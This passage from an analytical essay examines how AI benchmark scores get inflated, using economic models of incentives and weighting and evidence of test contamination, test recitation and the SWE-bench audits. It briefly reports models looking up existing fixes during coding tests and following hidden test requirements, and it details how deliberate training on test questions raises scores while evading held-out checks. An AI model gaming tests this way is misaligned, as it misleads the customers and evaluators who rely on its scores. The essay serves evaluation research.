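Suppose validity has halved, so that score noise has risen from 2 points to 4. New questions that restored validity would lower outsiders' uncertainty from 2.8 points to 1.8 if all developers inflated equally, but only from 3.0 to 2.6 if they inflated unequally (see the table above). New questions help more if they also reduce inflation, which they may do until developers see them. Esposito and Zhang's equation can't show how large this benefit is, because it takes ξ as given instead of deriving it from what developers stand to gain.

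They recommend keeping the questions in use secret and publishing the procedures: who governs the benchmark, how it selects experts, how it checks for contamination and when it retires questions. Their model supports this advice mostly because they assume that publishing questions increases contamination and that publishing procedures makes the organisation more accountable. The model also leaves out one advantage of public questions, which is that outsiders can find the faulty ones.

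### What combining benchmarks cancels

New expert questions are expensive, but anyone can combine the scores of benchmarks that already exist. To see what this achieves, split inflation into two parts and write a model's score on benchmark j as

yⱼ = θ + G + gⱼ + εⱼ.

G is inflation common to all benchmarks, for example from training a model on exam-style questions of every kind. gⱼ is inflation specific to one benchmark, which might come from adjusting the harness for that test alone. Averaging over many benchmarks shrinks gⱼ and εⱼ, because a developer with an unusually large boost on one test will often have a small one on another. Averaging doesn't shrink G, because it is the same in every score.

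If half of the variance in inflation is common to all benchmarks and half is specific to each one, then G, gⱼ and the score noise in the example each have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Outsiders' uncertainty is then 2.6 points with one benchmark and 1.9 with ten, and adding more benchmarks can't lower it below 1.8.

This calculation keeps inflation fixed, which is too optimistic. Outsiders give the average of ten benchmarks more weight than a single score, so developers have more reason to raise all their scores together. If common inflation grows in proportion to that weight, the uncertainty with ten benchmarks is about 2.2 points.

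It is hard to tell from scores how much of a developer's inflation is shared across benchmarks. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). This pattern would appear if a single underlying capability determined most scores, but developers that inflate their scores on every benchmark would also produce high correlations.

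Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a related ambiguity in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. It finds that a single dimension accounts for about half of the variance, and offers two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer that improves it does better on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

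The post finds some evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker dimension. Models at one end are good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at that end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end are all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models evidently didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result. However, the dimension is only borderline significant, and the analysis filled in many missing scores.

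Working on each ability separately isn't inflation if it makes the model better at what customers need. But a customer with an unusual task would learn less from the index in a contingent world, because developers may not have worked on that task. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, with questions that weren't in their training data, and checking whether the results match the general dimension. Such a test could also expose common inflation. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, though, because they don't know what it was trained on.

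The statistical method behind the index can't separate inflation shared across benchmarks from capability either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale by fitting both to the scores. A developer that inflates its score on one benchmark will do better there than its other results predict, but if it inflates its scores on all of them, its estimated capability goes up.

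Combining benchmarks at least forces a developer to work on more of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets in a benchmark suite as voters and the models as candidates, and analyzes how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set that would work. This offers limited protection, because a developer with a large budget can train on more datasets than necessary.

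### Committing to a lower weight

Outsiders could make slightly smaller errors by giving scores less weight than the evidence justifies. Frankel and Kartik show this for a decision-maker who announces a rule in advance and keeps to it. In the example, lowering the weight from 0.57 to about 0.50 would minimize the average error. The typical error would fall from 2.62 points to 2.56, and developers would spend about a quarter less on inflation.

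Because 0.57 is already the best weight for the inflation it produces, a slightly lower weight would barely reduce accuracy if inflation stayed the same. But the lower weight also makes developers inflate less unequally, and even a small reduction has a noticeable benefit. If the weight falls too far, outsiders ignore too much information, and the lost accuracy outweighs that benefit. In an example of Frankel and Kartik's with no score noise, the best weight is 0.59, compared with 0.68 in equilibrium.

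The gain from commitment can be larger if weak developers are the most eager to inflate. With the correlation of −0.5 considered earlier, the best commitment lowers the typical error from 3.2 points to 3.0. Frankel and Kartik prove that in more extreme cases, commitment can turn a nearly worthless measure into a nearly perfect one.

Frankel and Kartik's advice depends on what the reader wants to know. An investor may value skill at raising scores, because a developer who has it may also be good at adapting models to paying customers. In a version of Frankel and Kartik's example, the best weight to put on scores rises above the equilibrium weight once skill at gaming makes up more than 38% of what the reader cares about.

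A bigger obstacle is that the commitment is hard to keep. Once developers have responded to a weight of 0.50, the scores are more reliable and the most accurate weight is 0.61, so any customer would be tempted to use that instead. Frankel and Kartik observe that a bank that deliberately made poor use of credit data would lose out to its competitors, and that colleges face the same problem with test scores. AI customers and investors face it too. Each is also too small to change how much developers inflate, so one that used the lower weight on its own would only get worse estimates.

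Frankel and Kartik expect commitment to work for a decision-maker with market power, such as a search engine whose rankings websites try to influence. A government that buys a lot of AI services might qualify if its purchasing rules fixed how much a benchmark could count. A regulator could similarly write the weight into its rules, but it would have to resist changing them when the scores later seemed to deserve more trust.

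Someone who publishes a combined score can partly commit readers to relying less on easily distorted measures. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025), an intermediary combines several measures of a person's quality into one score. The best score for readers gives some measures less weight than they would otherwise deserve, to discourage distortion, and gives others more weight so that the score is still right on average. Readers prefer this score to seeing all the measures, because they could not then stop themselves from using the easily distorted ones.

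This works only if the intermediary changes the measures' relative weights. If it shrank every score by a fifth, readers would scale the scores back up. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an obvious place to try such weights, though Epoch AI designed it instead to compare models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to reach their ceiling. Epoch AI also publishes the results on individual benchmarks, so readers who disliked the weights could combine the scores differently.

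## How a benchmark's weights divide a developer's effort

The weights in a score affect what developers work on as well as what readers learn. A benchmark that reports the average over its questions gives every question the same weight, so a developer that wants a higher average will work on the questions where it can gain points with the least effort. These may not be the questions that matter most to customers. A developer can therefore misdirect its effort even if every point it gains reflects a real improvement.

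### Teaching what the test covers

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce the problem using the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which standardised tests don't cover. In their model, rewarding one task increases effort on it and, if other tasks compete for the same time, reduces effort on them.

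Suppose the same engineers at an AI developer work on a model's mathematics, which a benchmark measures, and on its ability to follow long instructions, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A point on either is worth 1 to customers, and the weight is what the developer earns for each measured point. Suppose also that a weight of 1 on mathematics leads the developer to gain 8 points there and lose 4 on instructions, compared with having no benchmark. Customers gain 4 overall, but the effort also costs 4 (costs again rise with the square of effort), so the benchmark produces no net benefit.

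When the benchmark gives mathematics a weight of 0.5, mathematics gains 4 points and instruction following loses 2. Subtracting 1 for the effort leaves a net benefit of 1. This is the best weight for a benchmark that covers only mathematics. A benchmark that gave both tasks a weight of 1 would raise each by 4 points, for a net benefit of 4 after subtracting 4 for the effort. If instruction following were more than twice as valuable as mathematics and nobody could measure it, it would be better not to reward mathematics at all.

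In an extreme case, any reward for one task takes all the effort from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder with such a bonus would rush the parts of the job that the homeowner can't easily check, so a fixed price works better. Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A benchmark's designer has no such control over a developer and can only change what the benchmark measures and how much each part counts.

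### How to choose the weights

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt this model to AI benchmarks. A benchmark has m items, which are usually single questions. A developer has n ways to improve its model, such as pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). The item scores are

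y = Aa + ε.

Here the vector a lists the effort on each activity, and the matrix A gives the points that a unit of each activity adds to each item. The noise ε averages zero and includes luck in both training and testing. Its covariance matrix Σ gives the variance of each item's noise and how much the noise in different items moves together. The effort costs ½aᵀCa, where the matrix C describes how expensive each activity is and whether doing more of one makes another more expensive.

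The designer publishes a single score, vᵀy, which adds up the item scores using the weights v. The developer values this score but dislikes risk, to a degree r. Its payoff is

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

It increases each activity until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when Ca = Aᵀv. Its best response is therefore

a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv.

With this effort, the expected item scores are Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Haupt and colleagues call M improvability. Each entry is the number of points one item gains when the weight on that item or another rises by 1. In the example with mathematics and instructions, M has 8 on the diagonal and −4 elsewhere.

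Finally, w lists what a point on each item is worth to society. The designer chooses v to maximise the value of the improvements minus the cost of effort and of risk:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

The best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

With one item and one activity, M is a single number x, Σ is a single variance s, and the formula becomes v* = xw/(x + rs). The table applies it to an item with w = 1 and r = 0.5, where s is the square of the noise in the second column.

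| Improvability x | Score noise (points) | Best weight v* | Improvement xv* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

An item should get less weight if it is noisy or hard to improve, because the developer then bears a lot of risk for little progress. If the developer doesn't mind risk (r = 0), noise and difficulty don't affect the weights, and each item's weight should equal its value. A plain average is then right only if all items are equally valuable.

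A plain average also depends on whether the designer averages over questions or benchmarks. Haupt and colleagues studied OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, supplied about 68% of the questions that remained in their analysis of noise. An average over those questions would mostly reflect performance on MMLU, while an average over benchmarks would give MMLU far less weight.

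In the model, the designer sets both the overall strength of the incentive and the proportions between items. In practice, readers can rescale a score as they like, so a designer controls only the proportions. This limits how directly a designer could use the formula.

The model also leaves out inflation. It assumes that society values the item scores themselves, so an inflated point would count as much as a real one. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for effort that only manipulates the measure, and note that it can justify weaker incentives, just as noise does. In the one-item case, suppose that each unit of weight produces z points of inflation in addition to x points of real improvement, and that the developer doesn't mind risk. The best weight is then xw/(x + z), which is the same formula with z in place of rs. If x is 10 and z is 5, the best weight is 0.67, and the developer adds 6.7 points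 of real improvement and 3.3 of inflation. Making the test harder to inflate would raise this weight, but making it more precise wouldn't change it.

### Developers that dislike risk and developers that seek reputation

The developer's response, C⁻¹Aᵀv, contains neither r nor Σ, so at given weights a risk-averse developer works just as hard on a noisy benchmark as on a precise one. Noise reduces real improvement only because the designer lowers the weights to reduce the developer's risk. Haupt and colleagues have in mind developers that hesitate to invest because a training run may disappoint. Such hesitation seems most plausible for a small company that can afford only one large run.

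In the career-concerns model, a developer cares only about its expected reputation, so risk doesn't deter it and noise affects it only through the updating weight b. Outsiders can't directly see either real improvement or inflation, so a point of either earns the developer bV. In the earlier example, reducing noise from 4 points to 2 raised b from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes both kinds of effort 60% more rewarding.

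The value of a precise benchmark therefore depends on which kind of developer takes it. With risk-averse developers, less noise lets the designer raise the weight and get more real improvement (8.3 points instead of 5.6 in the table). If developers are seeking reputation, less noise raises the weight whether or not anyone wants it to, and they put some of their extra effort into inflating their scores. If a higher weight adds 10 points of real improvement for every 5 points of inflation, two thirds of the additional points are real.

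Haupt and colleagues also consider two developers that don't mind risk and compete for a prize that goes to the higher score. Noise directly discourages effort in this case, because luck decides the winner more often. With a single item, doubling the noise halves the effort. The formula for the best weights keeps its shape, but another number replaces r and can be negative. When it is negative, the best benchmark gives extra weight to noisier items, which slows down a race in which both developers spend effort but customers use only the winner's model. If the score that weights items by their value to society has noise of 2 points, noisier items get this extra weight once winning is worth more than about 3.5 points of real improvement.

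### An audit of existing questions

To apply the formula, a designer would need to know what each question is worth, how easily developers can improve on it and how noisy it is. Haupt and colleagues estimated a stand-in for each on OLMES and ranked the questions separately on each measure. They didn't calculate the best weights, which would have required a value for r.

The measure of value came from a survey of 1,500 workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they would want people to stay involved. For each question, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 picked the five types of work activity that the question draws on most, and the question's value depended on what workers wanted for those activities. Only 6% of the weight fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance, when the model judged questions with automation in mind.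 Between 27% and 29% fell on activities where workers wanted little of either.

Mathematics did poorly by this standard. Of the 317 questions compared, 52 came from mathematics benchmarks. Eight questions, none of them from mathematics, were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other question was at least as good on both automation and assistance and better on one. The result was the same when two people, rather than the language model, labelled a sample of 28 questions.

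The ranking of individual questions is less reliable. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude as the judge, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. When the five activities counted equally instead of in order of importance, the correlation for automation was 0.33. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wishes are only one possible standard. This standard leaves out students, scientists and consumers, some of whom may value mathematics highly. A designer who gave those groups more weight could reach the opposite conclusion about mathematics.

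To measure improvability, the study compared 4-billion-parameter models from the EvoLM research family that had received different amounts of each type of training. It estimated how much each type raised the probability of a correct answer, and converted the amounts of training into dollars. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve on 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35.4% and pretraining on 14.3%. The median cost of improvement was 29 times as high for questions where pretraining was cheapest as for those where fine-tuning was cheapest.

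Haupt and colleagues conclude that equal weights steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning can improve, and that better weights would reduce this distortion. The second conclusion doesn't follow from their formula, which gives more weight to questions that are easier to improve, other things being equal. If the gains are real, developers should make the easiest improvements first. Easier questions should get less weight only if they are less valuable or if their gains are partly inflation.

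One result gives some reason to suspect inflation. According to the study, all of EvoLM's fine-tuning examples were mathematics problems, yet fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve on a question about tricks with trained dogs, at an estimated $385 for a 10% improvement. Mathematics problems can't teach a model much about dogs, so the examples may have helped it handle questions in general, or the estimate may be wrong. The question ranked 1,489th by cost, but the 95% confidence interval for its rank ran from 194th to 13,373rd.

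To measure noise, the study compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model from PolyPythias, a set of small models trained several times from different random seeds. Answers varied most on HellaSwag, which asks how a scene continues and includes wrong endings designed to fool weak models. When corrected for how often the model was right, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU. But the model's median success rate on MMLU questions was 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. MMLU may look precise because the model couldn't answer the questions and failed in the same way every time.

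All these models are far smaller than the ones whose scores customers read. Larger models might be less noisy on easy questions, but developers now compete on harder ones. Haupt and colleagues say they can't tell which effect would be larger without repeated training runs of a leading model, and no public set of such runs exists.

### Why one average misstates value in use

Using a single set of weights also assumes that society has one list of values, although customers use models for different things. AI models are good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. Gans (2026) shows in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that if an organisation chooses a model by its benchmark score, the model will do worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the model handles worst.

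If pₖ is the share of task category k in the organisation's work, qₖ its share in the benchmark and ℓₖ the model's error rate there, the gap between the error rate in use and on the benchmark is

Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)ℓₖ.

Suppose half of a benchmark is coding and half is questions about documents. An uneven model gets 5% of the coding tasks and 25% of the document tasks wrong, while an even model gets 16% of each wrong. The uneven model does better on the benchmark, with an average error of 15% against 16%. But a law firm that uses AI for documents 80% of the time and coding the rest would see errors on 21% of its tasks with the uneven model and 16% with the even one. Adding more questions in the same proportions wouldn't help the firm, because the uneven model's lead comes from the benchmark's weights rather than from noise.

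*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that such gaps usually make models look better than they are. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. A benchmark that took one question from each gap in a model's knowledge would similarly give the large gaps too little weight. If the things a model knows are scattered at random, its average error in use is twice its average error on such a benchmark. This remains true as models learn more, because all the gaps shrink in proportion. But the factor of two depends on how the benchmark's questions are chosen, and a benchmark that overrepresents hard tasks could make models look worse than they are.

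Gans recommends that providers report performance by task category so that organisations can apply their own weights. The law firm could then calculate the 21% itself. Reporting by category would probably also change developers' incentives. If the uneven model's error rate on documents fell from 25% to 15%, its benchmark average would improve by 5 points, but its average under the law firm's weights would improve by 8. A developer whose customers saw the categories would be rewarded for the 8-point improvement. In Haupt and colleagues' notation, customers' needs would determine the weights v, and no designer would have to estimate w. However, the needs of people who don't buy AI services would still have no weight.

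Category scores are noisier than the overall score because each is based on fewer questions. If a 500-question benchmark has two equal categories and a reader weights them 80 to 20, the standard error for a model that scores 70% rises from 2.0 points to 2.4. With ten categories of 50 questions, each category's score has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a developer could advertise whichever category turned out well by luck.

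Categories can also be too coarse. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies the same reasoning to easy and hard questions, and proves that a comparison between two models can become more distorted as the benchmark's mix of difficulty moves away from the one the reader cares about. A customer may also need to know about something no category records, such as robustness, or about tasks the evaluator doesn't know of. In simulations from Mansouri and Arai's *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026), prediction ranges that contained the true value 95% of the time for the property a benchmark measured did so only 10% of the time for one it didn't measure. Mansouri and Arai propose that benchmarks report which decisions their evidence can settle and what it would cost to settle the others.

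Reporting by category also conflicts with Ball's result that readers can be better off with one combined score because, with separate scores, they would rely too much on the measures that are easiest to distort. Ball's readers all want to know the same thing, whereas Gans's organisations want to know different things. An evaluator could partly address both concerns by publishing only the categories that are hard to inflate, if it knew which ones they were.

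## Training on the test's questions and format

The most direct way to raise a benchmark score is to train the model on the benchmark or on similar material. The benchmark's own questions can contaminate the training data by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web, but a developer can also add them deliberately. Training on the test task means using material that resembles a benchmark's tasks or format without containing its questions, such as multiple-choice questions from other exams.

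Memorising test answers increases inflation, g, but hardly increases true capability, θ. Practising similar tasks can increase both. Researchers agree that test questions don't belong in training data, whereas several developers openly say in their technical reports that they train on the test task.

### How test questions get into training data

*Gaperon*, the report on a set of open English and French models, looked for MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose data is public. The first version's data contained exact matches for 1% of the questions, and the second's contained matches for 24%. One source was an educational website that had copied much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations. The counts are rough because some matches are stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the search misses copies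 with different formatting.

Quality filters may explain part of the increase. Developers collect far more web text than they need and use a small model to pick the best documents. The Gaperon researchers hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among about 100,000 web documents and ranked the whole collection with four such filters. The filter used for OLMo 2 ranked every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. A developer that kept only the top 5% of documents would unintentionally make a leaked question about 20 times as common in its training data. The filter's designers had trained it to prefer text that answers short questions clearly, which exam questions with solutions closely resemble.

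It's less clear how much this kind of exposure raises scores. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model did 6.2 points better on the MMLU questions in its training data than on the others. But EuroLLM, which had different training data, did 6.4 points better on the same questions. EuroLLM may have learnt from the same websites, or the questions that people copy onto websites may be easier than the rest.

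The Gaperon researchers decided not to remove benchmark questions from their data because they expected to be compared with developers that hadn't removed them either. This kind of contamination doesn't fit well with the career-concerns model, in which each point of inflation takes effort, because a developer that doesn't clean its data saves work and may also gain points.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check is manageable for a small set of training tasks but much harder for trillions of words of web text. It would also miss training on different questions that practise the same kind of task, because it looks for copies and paraphrases.

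### Deliberate contamination in the Gaperon experiment

The Gaperon researchers also contaminated some of their models on purpose, to see what a dishonest developer could gain. They began with an 8-billion-parameter model called Young. A second version, Pepper, was trained further on ordinary material, including instructions and the training questions that some benchmarks publish. A third, Garlic, branched off from Pepper and was then trained on a final 100 billion tokens (word fragments) that included the benchmarks' test questions, some with the answer options shuffled.

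Without solved examples in the prompt, Young averaged 56.3 on 12 benchmarks and scored 43.9 on MMLU, while Garlic averaged 65.2 and scored 62.1 on MMLU. Pepper is the fairer comparison because it shared most of Garlic's extra training. It averaged 57.0 and scored 43.4 on MMLU, so training on the test questions added about 8 points to Garlic's average and 19 to its MMLU score.

Part of the gain on MMLU probably came from familiarity with the format. With five solved examples in the prompt, Pepper scored 52.0 and Garlic 64.9, which reduces Garlic's lead from 19 points to 13. Five examples can show a model how to answer a multiple-choice question, but they can't teach it the facts needed for MMLU.

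Garlic still got more than a third of MMLU wrong, even though it had trained on the answers. The researchers had to make test questions 16% of the final training mix to match the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B model. They think the rest of the mix stopped Garlic from memorising the test completely. When the share of test questions went above 75%, the model did memorise the test, but its scores collapsed if prompts were worded even slightly differently than in training.

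Larger models seem to benefit more from contamination. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Garlic's lead over Pepper with five solved examples was 0.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.4 at 8 billion and 15.0 at 24 billion. Commercial models are often larger still, so the 8-billion-parameter result may understate how much they could benefit.

The contaminated phase made up only about 2.5% of the 8-billion model's training, so inflating a score this way takes little training. However, it may make the model worse at writing. Another language model, Llama 3.3, rated short-story continuations by different versions of the model on a scale from 1 to 5. As the share of test questions rose from zero to half, the ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point, while grammar stayed about the same. Customers who use the model for writing might notice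 this decline, which wouldn't be visible in its benchmark scores.

An outsider who suspected contamination might test the model on other benchmarks. The researchers did this with four benchmarks that weren't in the training mix. The table compares Pepper with versions of Garlic whose final training included different shares of test questions.

| Benchmark left out of the mix | Pepper | Garlic, 8% | Garlic, 16% | Garlic, 50% |
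|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareQA (medical knowledge) | 39.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | 32.8 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| ANLI (logical inference) | 40.5 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Contamination didn't noticeably lower any of these scores, and it raised the CareQA score by up to 17 points. MMLU also includes medical questions, so part of the gain may be real medical knowledge that Garlic learnt from them. Garlic may also just have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. An evaluator who had used CareQA as a held-out test would have seen a large improvement and no sign of contamination.

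### Separating format practice from capability

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much practice on the test task affects comparisons between models. When the first version came out in July 2024, developers had recently begun to report such practice. Some added question-and-answer data to pretraining, and others chose the mix of pretraining text that gave the best benchmark results.

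The study covered 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. It described a model's accuracy as

A = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + δN + ε.

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the level below which models can only guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so δ is the newer models' lead at the same computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

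Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

To check the explanation, they gave the extra training to copies of only the older models. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had led older ones. After they trained both groups further, this lead disappeared too.

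The newer models might still have memorised MMLU's questions, so the study changed the format of the tests. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had almost no lead over older ones when tested this way.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, options not listed | Newer models' lead, options listed |
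|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

A model that had memorised the answers should do well in both formats. The newer models led only when the test listed the options and asked for a letter, so their advantage was mostly skill at multiple choice. (A model that had memorised only the letters of MMLU's answers would produce the same result on MMLU, but it wouldn't explain the results on the other two benchmarks.)

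Few customers need a model that is good at multiple choice, so the newer models' lead on MMLU was mostly inflation. Their lead on GSM8K is harder to classify, because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model some mathematics, and the newer models may have been better at it. Giving all the models the same training removes both kinds of advantage. The result shows that the older models could have caught up with little extra training, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model, but it doesn't prove that the original difference was unreal.

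All of these models are at least two years old, and developers' methods have since become more systematic. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how to choose pretraining text by its similarity to benchmark questions. The method scores 10 million documents against the questions, trains a classifier on the scores and uses it to filter the whole collection. Even the best-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions (about 0.5 out of 1), so a search for copied questions would find little, even though the benchmark had determined the choice of training text.

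Familiarity with a task can also change which model looks better. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on GSM8K than on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. The rankings became much more similar after each model trained on each test before taking it, first on a single question and then on the remaining questions, which were also used for the final evaluation. Much of the disagreement evidently came from unequal practice rather than unequal ability at the two kinds of mathematics.

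### Models that recite the test

Outsiders rarely see a developer's training data, but they can sometimes get a model to reproduce parts of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tried this with four public base models and 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a test question, and the model could keep writing after its answer. A test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

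The last two columns of the table give each model's average score on all 20 benchmarks, first as usual and then with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
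| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

After the adjustment, Baidu's model fell from first place to last. This is strong evidence that it had seen test questions but weak evidence about its capability, because the adjustment assumes that it would otherwise have failed every leaked question. On HumanEval, its score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which is the share of questions it didn't recite, all of which it solved. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the questions it recited and 86% of the others. Either the model is good at school mathematics or it had also memorised questions it didn't recite. The adjusted score is a lower bound, and the model's true capability could be much higher.

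Baidu's model wrote out several HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced a typing error in one of them, so it had almost certainly trained on a copy of the test file. But the recitations don't show how the file got into the training data. It is freely available online, so a web crawler could have collected it, or somebody could have added it. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models recited little, but that is inconclusive too, because the recitation test wouldn't detect paraphrased questions or answers that a model has learned but doesn't write out.

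*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for exposure in agents, repeating an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 have hidden tests that check for requirements missing from the instructions. While solving tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a requirement in 9 of 63 cases, and its predecessor Kimi K3 did so in 1 of 63. When prompted to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated one in 34 of 66 cases and K3 in 6 of 66.

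One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model could get plausible ranges from a music textbook, so a few of these cases may be good guesses. In a better test, Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task so that it contradicted the hidden requirement, and the model still followed the hidden requirement, which is hard to explain as a guess.

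### What the SWE-bench audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes both exposure and faulty tests in what was then the most prominent coding benchmark. To look for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models being questioned could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers.

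SWE-bench tasks come from popular open-source projects, so a model can learn a fix without seeing the benchmark. In one task from Django, a tool for building websites, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced this setting. A developer has good reason to train on Django's code and release notes, since its customers use Django, but the same training gives the model an unfair advantage on the benchmark.

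OpenAI also reviewed the 138 tasks (out of 500) that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). Most often, the tests required a detail, such as a function name, that the task description didn't give. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

Faulty tests lower scores, and exposure raises them, partly because a model can learn from it what a faulty test requires. If the 82 flawed tasks are practically unsolvable without inside knowledge and the rest are sound, an unexposed model can score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. This close to the limit, a lead of a few points could easily reflect exposure. When the best models scored around 50%, the sound tasks could still distinguish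 between them, so faulty tests probably distorted those comparisons less.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress in programming. This conclusion goes further than its evidence, because OpenAI didn't report what share of the tasks each model had seen. Without that figure, readers can treat earlier scores with more caution but can't correct them for exposure.

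OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's tests for exposure had found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. By then, the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%).

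Some of Pro's flaws lower scores, such as overly strict tests and misleading descriptions. Others raise them, because some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark should be very hard to pass honestly, which would limit honest scores to around 75% to 77%, but the best score is higher. Models may have guessed what some strict tests required, but the high score also fits Cursor's finding that models often looked up the existing fix during the test.

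Broken tasks can't explain all of the rise. Even if models had failed every one of them at first and passed every one eight months later, that would account for at most 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points came from tasks that the reviewers considered sound. Models may have seen some of those too, but they would need a lot of exposure to gain that much without any real progress.

### Comparing public with private questions

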